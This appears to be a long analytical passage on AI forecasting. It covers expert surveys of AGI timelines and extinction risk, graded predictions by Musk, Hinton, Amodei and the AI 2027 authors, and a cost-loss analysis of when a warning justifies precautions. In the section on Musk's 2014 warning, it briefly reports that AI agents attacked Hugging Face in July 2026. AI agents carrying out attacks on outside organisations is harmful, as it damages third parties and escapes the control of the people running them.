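In eight years the expected wait shrank by 27 years. These forecasts may have other flaws, but the predicted date has not kept receding as time passed. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an earlier, smaller poll whose median respondent expected high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050, on a somewhat easier definition. The newest AI Impacts date falls in the same decade, so the expected wait is much shorter now than it was at the time of that poll.

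Three revisions in a row towards earlier dates suggest that respondents have been slow to react. Forecasters who can tell which way their next revision will go should make it immediately, so revisions should be as likely to go later as earlier. This is only weak evidence, because three moves in a row towards earlier dates would happen by chance one time in eight.

A single median also hides how unsure the respondents are. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends pooling the 2023 answers about tasks with those about occupations and quoting two points, a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

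In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND drafted largely by language models, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all shifted towards earlier dates for AGI. They think this agreement between independent methods strengthens the evidence. But it does so only to the extent that the methods are independent, and the people who answer surveys, bet on markets and build models all watched the same product launches. They also say that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check anyone's calibration.

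*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP project, which surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public every month. According to Portfolio, the public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of the forecasts. For instance, the experts thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median forecast was 10%. The median expert, in turn, expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

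The experts in the 2022 tournament underestimated the chance of the benchmark results that followed, and the panel's experts may be too cautious as well. Prieto's results are a reason not to assume this, because forecasters who underestimate benchmark results may still be about right, or too high, on how many working hours AI will assist.

### How large a risk researchers see

AI Impacts also asks respondents how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% in 2023. In the newest edition, the median was 10% and the mean was about 18%. According to Portfolio, 51% of respondents in that edition gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

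Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%" is therefore not unusual among AI researchers. But his claim is much bolder than theirs, because it covers only extinction within ten years, while the survey question has no deadline and includes permanent loss of power. Someone who expects humanity to lose control of its affairs in 2150 but live on in comfort could answer 50% to the AI Impacts question and 0% to Hubinger's.

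Only about 10% of the survey's 19,874 invitations received a reply, and the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, because those companies publish less than they used to. In a different study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer. That is compatible with the survey's results, because a person can think a disaster is 10% likely and still worry more about something that is already happening.

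Researchers disagree widely on this question, which the median doesn't show. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed the 2023 answers and found that the middle 90% of researchers ranged from 0% to 70%. He then put the same question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% ranged only from 3.5% to 15.8%. He thinks the models probably echo published surveys and other human writing, so their agreement adds little evidence. A chatbot asked whether 10% is alarmist may just repeat that figure.

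*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is one of the few expert surveys to ask about disasters that could occur soon enough to check. Over three rounds in late 2025, its 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 under business as usual. If those outcomes were independent, the chance of reaching 2031 without any of them would be at most 15%. So five years without a catastrophe would count against the experts' estimates, though not against Hubinger's view.

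The definition might let them avoid it, since its examples of a catastrophic outcome include more than a million deaths and more than $100 billion in financial losses. A single cyberattack could cause losses that large without killing anyone. The 18 risks also overlap, because the same attack might count as both a dangerous capability and a weapon, so a period without a catastrophe is more likely than 15%.

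### From benchmarks to catastrophe

The superforecasters' estimate of a 2.3% chance that AI would win an Olympiad gold medal sounded moderate in 2022, as the estimate of 2051 for the Putnam had in 2016. People seldom call such numbers alarmist, but both were bad forecasts. A critic who calls a bold claim alarmist therefore can't use the moderation of his own estimate as evidence that it is right. A forecast of little change also needs grounds. It often has them in politics, where most things stay much the same from one year to the next, but AI benchmark scores have not been that stable.

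The superforecasters' error about the speed of AI progress can explain only a small part of the gap between their 0.38% estimate for extinction and the experts' 3%. The chance that AI causes extinction this century is roughly the chance that sufficiently powerful AI arrives, multiplied by the chance that it then kills everyone. Suppose a superforecaster who says 0.38% gives powerful AI a 75% chance of arriving by 2100. She must then think that such an AI, if it arrives, has about a 0.5% chance of killing everyone. If she learned that its arrival was certain, her estimate for extinction would rise to 0.5%, which is a sixth of the experts' figure.

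To get near 3%, she would have to change her mind about what such a system would do and whether people could stop it, and MATH and MMLU scores measure neither. Earlier arrival could raise the second figure indirectly, by leaving more years of exposure before 2100 and less time to learn how to control the systems. But estimating the size of that increase requires a judgement about danger, and neither group has a track record on such judgements.

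## Public statements about AI that have come due

Survey and tournament questions have fixed wording and a date. Most AI predictions that people argue about are remarks from interviews and social media, so graders must decide what the speaker meant. A strict grader takes the words in their ordinary sense and holds the speaker to the stated date. A lenient grader accepts a narrower sense if the context supports it, credits a forecast that was nearly right, or lets the event arrive late by up to 30% of the time between the forecast and its predicted date, as the Tauri Group's analysts did.

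### Elon Musk's dates

Musk has said when AI will overtake people often enough for his answers to form a series.

| When he said it | AI passes any one person | AI passes all people combined |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | 2030 to 2040 | No date |
| July 2020 | Before mid-2025 | No date |
| May 2022 | By 2029 | No date |
| March 2024 | 2025 | By 2029 |
| April 2024 | End of 2025, or "within two years" | By about April 2029 |
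| October 2024 | Within a year or two | 2028 or 2029 |
| December 2024 | End of 2025 | Perhaps 2027 or 2028, almost certainly by 2030 |
| September 2025 | 2026 | 2030 |
| January 2026 | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | 2030 or 2031 |
| July 2026 | No date | About mid-2031 |
| August and September 2026 | End of 2027, or 2028 at the latest | No date |

In 2017, Musk responded to AI Impacts' first survey, whose respondents expected machines to outdo people at every task around 2060. He thought it would be "closer to 2030 to 2040", according to Chirinos (2022), in *Elon Musk’s wildest predictions about the future*. That was bold at the time and looks reasonable now, since the survey's most recent estimate is 2042. But Musk abandoned that prediction, and by July 2020 he expected AI "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years, as The Independent reported.

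In March 2024 Elon Musk was answering Ray Kurzweil, who had just said again on a podcast that AI would match any person by 2029, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Elon Musk predicts AI will likely be smarter than 'all humans combined'*. The phrase "within two years" comes from an interview the next month, reported by HeraldLIVE (2024). New Atlas quotes his remarks from October 2024, The Singju Post has a transcript from September 2025, and NDTV (2026) covers his January 2026 appearance at Davos. He gave the July 2026 date to The Economist, according to Nairametrics' *Elon Musk says AI could surpass all human intelligence within five years* (2026).

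The last row combines two of Musk's posts on X. On 31 August he wrote that AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Free Press Journal's *AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End* (2026) points out that this claim leaves out physical work. In September he wrote that AI would "beat all fields" by the end of 2027 or 2028.

Between March 2024 and September 2026, his date for AI passing any one person moved from the end of 2025 to the end of 2027, a delay of about 0.8 years for every year that passed. If we use the latest date he allowed each time, the delay is about 1.2 years per year. For AI passing everyone combined, he said "five years" in both April 2024 and July 2026, so the date moved one year later for every year that passed. If we start from the March 2024 post instead and read "by 2029" as the end of that year, the delay is about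 0.7 years per year.

Elon Musk's predicted date for AI passing any one person moved about ten years earlier between 2017 and 2024, but it has since moved later. Mehta (2026), in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*, writes that his timeline "keeps shrinking", which has been false since 2024. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, correctly says that Musk quietly pushed the date back from 2025 to 2027. Marcus offered to bet him a million dollars on each occasion and got no reply.

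Musk's stated confidence makes his changing forecast hard to defend as consistent. A forecaster can consistently keep an event five years away if he thinks it is about equally likely in any year, but in December 2024 Musk put the probability that AI would exceed all humans combined by 2030 at about 100%. In January 2026 he was still "confident" of 2030 on a podcast, according to Fortune, but said "2030 or 2031" at Davos that same month. His July date falls after the deadline he had once called almost certain, and he did not explain the change.

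Musk's forecasts that have clearly come due, from July 2020 and from March, April and December 2024, all failed on a strict reading. The researcher Jessica Taylor, who posts as jessicata on the forum LessWrong, grades AI predictions there every year. She marked the March 2024 forecast "mostly false", adding that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. Musk himself seems to have thought that the event had not happened, because he was still predicting it in January 2026, though a lenient grader could point out that a 2025 chatbot knew more facts than any person alive.

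Reporters also changed Musk's prediction about all humans combined. Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, wrote that within five years AI would be smarter than "every human on earth", which is hardly different from being smarter than any one human. The Irish Times (2024) wrote that AI's capabilities would probably exceed those of all humans. In the longer quotation Marcus gives, Musk was talking about "the total amount of sort of sentient compute". If he meant computing power, a count of chips could prove him right in 2029 even if AI had not outperformed humanity at anything.

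### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, told a Toronto conference in November 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that "it might be 10 years".

Hinton's five years ended in 2021, when no hospital could have replaced its radiologists with software. Demand for radiologists has grown since. In 2025, American training programmes offered a record number of places, and the Mayo Clinic employed about 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

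His narrower claim has some support. In a Swedish trial with 80,000 women, breast screening with AI found at least as many cancers as the usual reading by two radiologists, and cut the work of reading scans by 44%. But radiologists still took part in the AI group, so the trial does not show that AI does better alone. Someone could predict image analysis correctly and still be wrong about the profession, because radiologists also advise other doctors and carry out procedures, and hospitals have kept ordering more scans.

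Hinton's ten-year deadline falls in November 2026. Even if a grader accepts that deadline and the narrower meaning of his prediction, his advice to stop training radiologists was bad. Radiologists train for about five years after medical school, so if hospitals had stopped taking trainees in 2017, they would have begun to run short of new radiologists in about 2022, just as demand was rising.

### Ninety per cent of whose code?

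On 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei said that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. The first deadline passed in September 2025. jessicata graded the forecast "false in the relevant sense", and readers of her list then argued about which code Amodei had meant.

Amodei could have meant all code written anywhere. jessicata rejects this measure because anyone can write a script that generates endless useless code. She prefers to count code that large technology companies accept into their products, and thinks AI wrote less than 90% of it at the time. One commenter noted that Amodei had been talking about jobs in the transcript, which suggests that he meant economically useful code. He could also have meant code at Anthropic, his own company. Some people call this the charitable reading, but the same commenter doubted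 that it was, because AI might write a larger share at firms that produce repetitive software. However, Anthropic has a strong incentive to use its own product.

In October 2025 Amodei said that the forecast had come true within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. Anthropic's own figures make this doubtful for the company as a whole. Its *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026. The share could have been above 90%, but Anthropic would probably have said so. Amodei's second deadline, for essentially all code, had also passed by then.

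Under a strict reading, Amodei was wrong on both dates. A lenient grader might accept that AI wrote 90% of the code in some teams by the autumn of 2025. He also deserves credit for the direction, because Anthropic says Claude wrote only a few per cent of the company's code before February 2025. Someone who dismissed his forecast and expected 10% by the following spring would have been much further off.

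### The year in the title of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month story about the arrival of superintelligence, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland and two colleagues. In the story, AI becomes a superhuman programmer in early 2027 and a superintelligence by the end of that year. Those predictions have not come due, but the ones about 2025 have.

Some of the predictions in AI 2027 were exact enough to check. The scenario predicted that AI agents would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. The best models scored about 75% that August. In February 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleagues graded the predictions for all of 2025. They estimated very roughly that the measurable quantities had moved at 65% of the predicted pace, and judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on schedule.

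If everything after April 2025 also happened at 65% of the predicted pace, the superhuman programmer would arrive around spring 2028 and superintelligence around mid-2029. This adjustment is crude because AI speeds up its own development in the story, so early delays could have a much larger effect later. The 65% is also an average of very different things. The people who calculated it had their reputations at stake, but leniency is less of a worry because the figure they reported counted against them.

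The title of AI 2027 caused more argument than the grades. Kokotajlo's median date at publication was 2028, and Lifland's was later. Critics complained that the title made the forecast sound more urgent than its writers believed. When Kokotajlo and Lifland went on to publish later dates, some newspapers reported that they had postponed the end of the world, as if 2027 had been their central estimate.

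Kokotajlo's defence is that 2027 was the most likely year, which is compatible with a median of 2028 because the most likely year can come before the median. A story also has to be set in some year. These points are fair, and the published forecasts did give the later medians. But many more people see a title than read a forecast, and the writers could have expected them to take 2027 as the prediction.

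jessicata's list includes a later calculation by Lifland that puts an automated programmer in May 2031, a superhuman AI researcher in March 2032 and superintelligence in July 2034. He got these dates by setting every parameter in a model to his median value, which doesn't necessarily give his median date for the result. In April 2026 he and Kokotajlo moved their forecasts earlier again. Critics can call this inconsistent, but good forecasters should revise in both directions as evidence arrives. Musk's dates since 2024 have moved in only one.

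### What the sceptics predicted

Marcus made one of the few correct predictions on jessicata's list. At the end of 2024, he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, agreed on ten challenges for AI, including following the plot of a new film, writing a Pulitzer-quality book and making a Nobel-quality discovery. Marcus then predicted that no single system would solve more than four of them by the end of 2025.

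jessicata thought AI could perhaps do one, a test of reading comprehension. A commenter thought that Claude Opus 4.5 could probably also do a second, which asks for more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. In September 2026 Marcus put the number solved at "approximately zero". These three counts differ, but all of them make his prediction correct, so the choice of grader doesn't matter here.

It was a fairly safe prediction, however, because several of the challenges are beyond almost every human. The bet between the two men is a better test, because Brundage wins only if AI can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if he loses, and Brundage will give $20,000 if he does. Marcus had reason to accept those stakes if he thought he had more than a 9% chance of winning, so the terms are strong evidence of Brundage's confidence but very weak evidence of Marcus's.

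In March 2022 Marcus made his best-known claim, that deep learning was "hitting a wall". ChatGPT appeared eight months later, and AI systems have since passed many tests that they failed when he wrote it. But they still make things up, which was one of his main complaints. Because he gave no date or list of what AI would fail to do, he can always defend the claim.

The economist Bryan Caplan took a bigger risk in January 2023, when he bet that no AI would get A's on five of six of his exams before 2029. ChatGPT had earned a D on his midterm. GPT-4 came out about two months after the bet, in March, and got an A. Some readers suspected that the model had been trained on his online answers, so he gave it a new exam, and it got another A. Caplan wrote that AI enthusiasts had "cried wolf for decades", but that GPT-4 was the wolf.

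jessicata's own forecast also underestimated AI. In 2023 she expected that by 2025 a certain word puzzle might be solved but "something nearby that's easy for humans" would not be. When GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 solved the puzzle at the first attempt, she marked herself wrong. A lenient grader could have marked her right, because AI surely still fails at some puzzle that people find easy.

### A warning that people called hysterical

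In 2014 Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" and warned that something seriously dangerous would happen within five years, or ten at most. He added that this was "not a case of crying wolf". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, considered his warnings "hysterical", according to *Maiden Voyage*, a forum copy of a 2020 interview.

Musk's ten-year deadline passed in late 2024. By then a self-driving test car had killed a pedestrian and criminals were using chatbots for fraud, but he had been talking about AI that escapes human control, so on a strict reading he was wrong. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, less than two years after the deadline and within the 30% margin. A lenient grader could call that attack seriously dangerous even though nobody died.

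That late success would not make his deadline well grounded. In 2014 no AI system could hold a sensible conversation, so he had little basis for expecting a disaster within five years. That part of his warning was alarmist. His advice at the time to be "super careful" needed much less evidence. By July 2026 he had chosen to "look on the bright side", though he told The Economist that the risk was still "not zero".

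Brundage's warning is harder to grade. In 2025 he wrote that AI able to cause a very serious incident, with billions of dollars in damage or hundreds of deaths, would apparently arrive that year. jessicata marked this "likely false" because she saw no strong sign of it. But Brundage predicted only the capability, which could have existed without anyone using it to cause such damage, so a year without such an incident is only weak evidence against him.

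### Nine statements and two verdicts

Two of the predictions for 2026 on jessicata's list have also come due. Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher, wrote that models would be able to work alone for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. METR, a research group, measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete by how long a skilled person would need for them. Early in the year, it put Claude Opus 4.6 at about twelve hours, but the model succeeds at tasks of that length only half the time. Few employers would say that a worker with that success rate can do a day's work.

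The forecaster Peter Wildeford thought it "very likely" that data centres of at least one gigawatt would be fully operational before mid-2026. In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI put the largest data centre in operation at about 946 megawatts, some 5% short of a gigawatt.

| Statement | Deadline | Outcome | Strict verdict | Lenient verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2014: "something seriously dangerous" within ten years | Late 2024 | AI agents attack Hugging Face in July 2026 | Wrong | Right, but late |
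| Hinton, 2016: AI will "do better than radiologists" | November 2021, or 2026 | AI helps to read scans, and hospitals employ more radiologists | Wrong | Right about some scans |
| Caplan, 2023: no AI will get A's on five of six exams | January 2029 | GPT-4 gets an A on both exams he gives it in 2023 | Wrong | Wrong |
| Musk, 2024: "smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Uneven abilities, and Musk names later dates | Wrong | Wrong |
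| Amodei, 2025: AI "writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | More than 80% at Anthropic in May 2026 | Wrong | Right about some teams |
| *AI 2027*, on events in 2025 | End of 2025 | About 65% of the predicted pace | Wrong | Right about the direction |
| Marcus, 2025: no system will solve "more than 4" of ten tasks | End of 2025 | Two at most | Right | Right |
| Schrittwieser, 2025: AI can work "for full days" | Mid-2026 | Twelve-hour tasks, half of them successful | Wrong | Right |
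| Wildeford, 2025: "fully operational 1GW data centers" | Mid-2026 | About 946 megawatts | Wrong | Nearly right |

The strict grader counts one of the nine statements as correct (11%), while the lenient grader gives at least some credit to seven (78%). Both figures are accurate, so a writer could use the first to dismiss AI predictions as worthless or the second to defend them.

### People who keep score

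Of the eleven predictions about 2025 that jessicata graded, eight overestimated AI progress, one underestimated it, one was partly right, and Marcus's was right. She calls the predictions she gathers each year a "convenience sample" and warns that people who make striking predictions about the next year tend to be those who expect the most progress.

The journalist Dylan Matthews, by contrast, dismissed the risk from AI as speculation in an article he wrote after attending a 2015 effective altruism conference, where most conversations were about that risk. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), he says it is "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong. Several people he met at the conference went on to do important work on AI, including Chris Olah, who co-founded Anthropic.

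Matthews also says that Wildeford and the researcher Ajeya Cotra made very accurate predictions at the end of 2024 about AI in 2025, although they expected AI companies to earn much less than they did. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and Matthews expects the total to be $650 billion to $700 billion. Matthews counts this forecast as a success, but by his figures it was 20% to 26% too low, and a strict grader might have called an equally large overestimate a failure.

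Matthews and jessicata do not really contradict each other. Many of the predictions on her list are one-year claims by executives and enthusiasts on social media. He is mostly judging a bet, made over a decade ago, that AI would become extremely important, and he concludes that the worriers were right about this and he was wrong. He does not count his disagreement with their exact view of the danger as part of that mistake. His evidence is about how fast AI improved and how much it came to matter, so it is little help in estimating the chance that AI kills everyone.

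Matthews's choice of examples favours the worriers. He remembers the people who became prominent, and they became prominent partly because AI did. Anyone at the conference who gave up a career for a theory that led nowhere is less likely to appear in his essay. Picking the best forecasters after the results are known creates a similar bias. If 400 people answered ten yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, about four of them would get at least nine right. Matthews does mention the Extropians, a group of futurists whose forecasts went badly wrong. He also discloses that he works for the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has funded work on AI risk for years.

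Other lists select for failed predictions, so they can't show how often predictions fail. Mueller's list of failed prophecies is one example, and Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous online archive, is another. The archive's entry for Musk's March 2024 post includes a field headed "Why it is considered incorrect". The archive marks the entry as closed, although the post also contains the prediction about 2029, which nobody can grade yet.

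Even a careful list-maker can misread old predictions. Forethought predicted a century of progress within ten years of the arrival of transformative AI, whenever that was, but jessicata originally gave the forecast a deadline of 2035. She corrected the entry after a reader objected. Another author told her that his prediction had not expired yet. She also marked a forecast as simply false when it had given a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics in 2025. That forecast's Brier score is 0.36, whereas a prediction made with certainty would have scored 1 (lower is better).

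People who grade their own predictions can err in either direction. Amodei graded himself generously, while jessicata was harsher on herself than necessary, perhaps because someone who publishes other people's mistakes wants to look fair. It is safer to use several graders with no stake in the result, as Armstrong did with Kurzweil's predictions.

The small sample would be a problem even without these biases. If the nine statements in the table had been chosen at random from all public AI predictions, one success would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to 48%, at the usual 95% confidence level, and seven successes with a rate from 40% to 97%. Estimating the rate to within ten percentage points would take about a hundred randomly chosen statements.

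One reader of jessicata's list suggested writing a program to collect every checkable prediction by the hundred most influential people in AI and have a language model grade them. This would give a large enough sample and stop list-makers from choosing the statements they remember. But starting from today's most influential people would favour those whose predictions had helped to make them influential, so the list of names would have to date from the year of the predictions.

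## When an unlikely harm still justifies a warning

Someone who warns of a 10% danger thinks the harm probably won't happen but wants people to act anyway. Whether they should act depends partly on how bad the harm would be and how burdensome the precaution is. Neither factor affects a list of right and wrong predictions or a Brier score, which measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. If a dam has a 10% chance of bursting tonight, the people living below it have an excellent reason to leave home, even though the dam will probably hold.

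### The cost-loss rule

Meteorologists have a simple rule for such decisions. Suppose a precaution costs C and completely prevents a loss L, which otherwise has probability p. Taking the precaution costs C for certain. Doing nothing costs pL on average. The precaution is therefore worth taking if

C < pL, which is the same as p > C/L.

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the rule to Aesop's fable. If six villagers each give up an hour's work worth $10 to chase a wolf, the precaution costs $60. A wolf that kills three sheep worth $200 each causes a loss of $600. The threshold is 60/600, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. If the chance is only just above 10% each time, about nine in ten of his alarms will be false, and his first three will all be false about 73% of the time. The villagers in the fable stopped coming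 after two or three false alarms, so an honest boy with good judgement could have lost their trust as quickly as Aesop's lying boy did.

Most precautions don't work every time. If one prevents the loss in a fraction e of cases, it saves epL on average, and the threshold rises to C/(eL). With a cost of 1 and a loss of 50, the threshold is 2% for a precaution that always works and 4% for one that works half the time.

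A sound warning of a 10% chance of harm is well above both thresholds. If there were a hundred independent warnings like this, the harm would happen about ten times, so ignoring them all would cost 500. Acting on them all would cost 100 if the precaution always worked. If it worked half the time, the total would be 350, with 100 for the precautions and 250 for the five harms that still happened. People would be right to act on every warning, even though in about ninety cases the harm would not have happened anyway.

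The rule minimises the average cost, which suits someone who faces many similar decisions. Stephenson (2025) extends the model to include the variance of the total loss, which matters to anyone who could not survive an unlucky run of losses. People buy fire insurance for this reason, although on average it costs more than it pays out. Extinction is irreversible, so the same reasoning would favour acting even when the probability is somewhat below the threshold.

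The threshold also differs between people. An AI company would lose revenue from a ban on training new models, while most of the public would lose much less, and both would suffer in a catastrophe. Roulston and Smith point out that a forecaster who only says "take shelter" has made an assumption about what everyone would lose by sheltering and by not sheltering. If she states the probability, people can compare it with their own thresholds.

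### Enormous losses

As L grows, C/L shrinks towards zero, so someone who puts a high enough value on what might be lost can use the rule to demand any precaution against any danger. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). Pascal's wager is the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal hell makes it rational to believe in God. Some people who worry about extinction count everyone who might ever live as part of the loss. If that is 10^16 people, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction means an expected loss of ten million lives, and someone with almost any far-fetched theory of extinction could use the rule to justify a larger budget than a health ministry's.

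The crank's argument also supports doing the opposite of what he wants, since his precaution might itself have a one-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction. With probabilities that small, nobody can tell which choice is safer.

If we count only the eight billion or so people alive today, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction amounts to eight expected deaths, which would not justify a vast programme. A 10% chance amounts to 800 million. Suppose a $1 trillion programme would cut the risk from 10% to 9%. It would save 80 million lives on average, at $12,500 each, far less than rich countries routinely spend to save a life. If the programme instead removed a tenth of a 0.38% risk, the superforecasters' median for this century, each life saved would cost about $330,000, which is still low by the standards of American safety regulation.

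The objection is a good one against tiny probabilities, but Evan Hubinger's warning depends on whether his 10% estimate is roughly right and whether anyone knows how to reduce that risk, not on astronomical numbers of future people.

### Precautions that do harm

A precaution can also cause harm, as the swine flu vaccine did in 1976. Halting AI development might delay new medicines or let less careful developers take the lead. Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction.

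The rule can include such harms as part of the cost. In the example with a loss of 50, suppose the precaution has a 3% chance of causing a loss of the same size. This raises its cost by 1.5, to 2.5. The threshold rises to 5% if the precaution always works and to 10% if it works half the time, in which case acting on a 10% warning would only break even. Two people who agree on Hubinger's number can therefore disagree about a ban because one of them thinks it has a small chance of backfiring.

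It can also be unclear which probability to use, because the rule is based on the chance of harm without the precaution, and a forecast may already take the precaution into account. A reader's comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives the example of an asteroid that everyone is sure engineers will deflect. Forecasters would put the chance of an impact near zero, but that would be no reason to cancel the deflection. The commenter doubts that anyone can define a no-precaution baseline for AI, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product. If Hubinger's 10% already accounts for some precautions, the risk without them must be higher.

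### Narayanan and Kapoor against the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly object that nobody has a sound basis for putting any number into the rule. They accept forecasting as an academic exercise or as a help to private companies. But they argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes those people a justification they could reasonably accept, especially if the restriction burdens some people much more than others. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would hurt those who benefit from open models.

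Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. Astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to rare large ones because the physics is well understood, but there is no comparable theory of what a superintelligence would do. The third way is personal judgement, and estimates in the 2022 extinction tournament differed more than a hundredfold. Narayanan and Kapoor think the forecasters' written reasons didn't help, because they were mostly speculation that anyone might offer.

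A good track record doesn't solve the problem either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, reliably identifying the better forecaster would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could detect a habit of exaggerating rare dangers.

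The numbers are this huge because only one event in a hundred in their example has a probability below 1%. A test using only rare dangers would need far fewer forecasts. If 300 independent dangers each have a 1% chance of happening, there is about a 95% chance that at least one will happen. So if someone made those 300 forecasts and none of the dangers happened, the estimates would already look too high. But nobody has 300 independent AI catastrophes to forecast, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right in practice that track records can't settle the dispute.

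They also suspect the estimates are too high, because people inclined to give high estimates are more likely to become AI researchers or forecasters. They call the typical view in the AI safety community "rather alarmist". They say less about why the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

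### Replies, and what a threshold can settle

*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) defends the use of probabilities for rare and unprecedented events, including in policy. Hickman discloses that she works for Metaculus. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's automatic summary, she argues that numbers make it possible to track who predicts AI progress accurately, and that they complement other tools such as scenario planning. Tracking accuracy helps most with short-term questions, where Narayanan and Kapoor also see a use for forecasts. *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), from the podcast Doom Debates, accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian epistemology, the theory of how evidence should change a person's degrees of belief.

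In a comment under the essay, another reader raises what seems a more serious objection, that if the risk is so uncertain, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. They recommend policies that would do good even if the risk were negligible, and the commenter asks whether policies shouldn't also do good if the risk is high.

A government can use the cost-loss rule without a precise probability, as long as it knows whether the probability is above or below a precaution's threshold. The table shows three invented precautions, each of which would completely prevent a loss of 1,000. It compares their thresholds with the tournament medians of 0.38% and 3% for this century and with Hubinger's 10%, ignoring the difference in deadlines.

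| Precaution | Cost | Threshold | Worth taking at 0.38%? | At 3%? | At 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, such as reporting accidents | 1 | 0.1% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Moderate, such as outside inspection of every large model | 10 | 1% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Expensive, such as a temporary ban | 50 | 5% | No | No | Yes |

People who disagree widely about the probability of extinction should still agree on the cheap precaution, though their disagreement matters for the other two. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that even 0.38% may be a vast overestimate, as they say in the essay, and that a precaution must therefore be worth having for other reasons. Accident reporting probably meets that standard. But the standard would exclude any precaution whose only benefit was preventing extinction, however cheap, which seems too strict.

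A threshold also helps readers judge whether a stated probability is high enough to justify a warning. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. That is more than seven times the 2% threshold in the example with a cost of 1 and a loss of 50.

Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative, developed in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), is to make society more resilient to many kinds of AI failure instead of restricting who can build the technology. Some people who take the danger seriously share their doubts about the figures. In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% seemed a not unreasonable estimate, but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate" (Samrat X and Sharma, *The men building AI want us to fear it*, 2026).

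### What false alarms cost

The calculation so far assumes that the only harm from a false alarm is the wasted precaution. A false alarm does more harm if it leads people to ignore the next warning. Roulston and Smith show that this can raise the best threshold far above C/L. In their simplest case, the share of people who obey warnings equals the threshold, so half obey if forecasters warn only when the probability is at least 50%. If the precaution costs very little compared with the loss, the best threshold is about 58%, close to the 60% that Britain's Met Office used for early warnings of severe weather.

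That result depends on forecasters giving high probabilities as often as low ones. If confident forecasts are rare and people tolerate few false alarms, raising the threshold reduces the average loss by less than 5%, because hardly any forecasts would reach it. AI catastrophe looks more like the second case, since waiting until experts are 58% sure could mean never warning anyone.

Tornadoes offer the best field evidence on whether false alarms make people complacent, because about three in four American tornado warnings are false. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false alarm rates, controlling for other factors. Where the false alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher. The paper also found that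 false alarms and the length of advance warning had effects of similar size, and concluded that the weather service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes. Forecasters have since raised their threshold for issuing a warning, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*.

Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and did not observe whether people took shelter. Surveys that asked people about this disagree.

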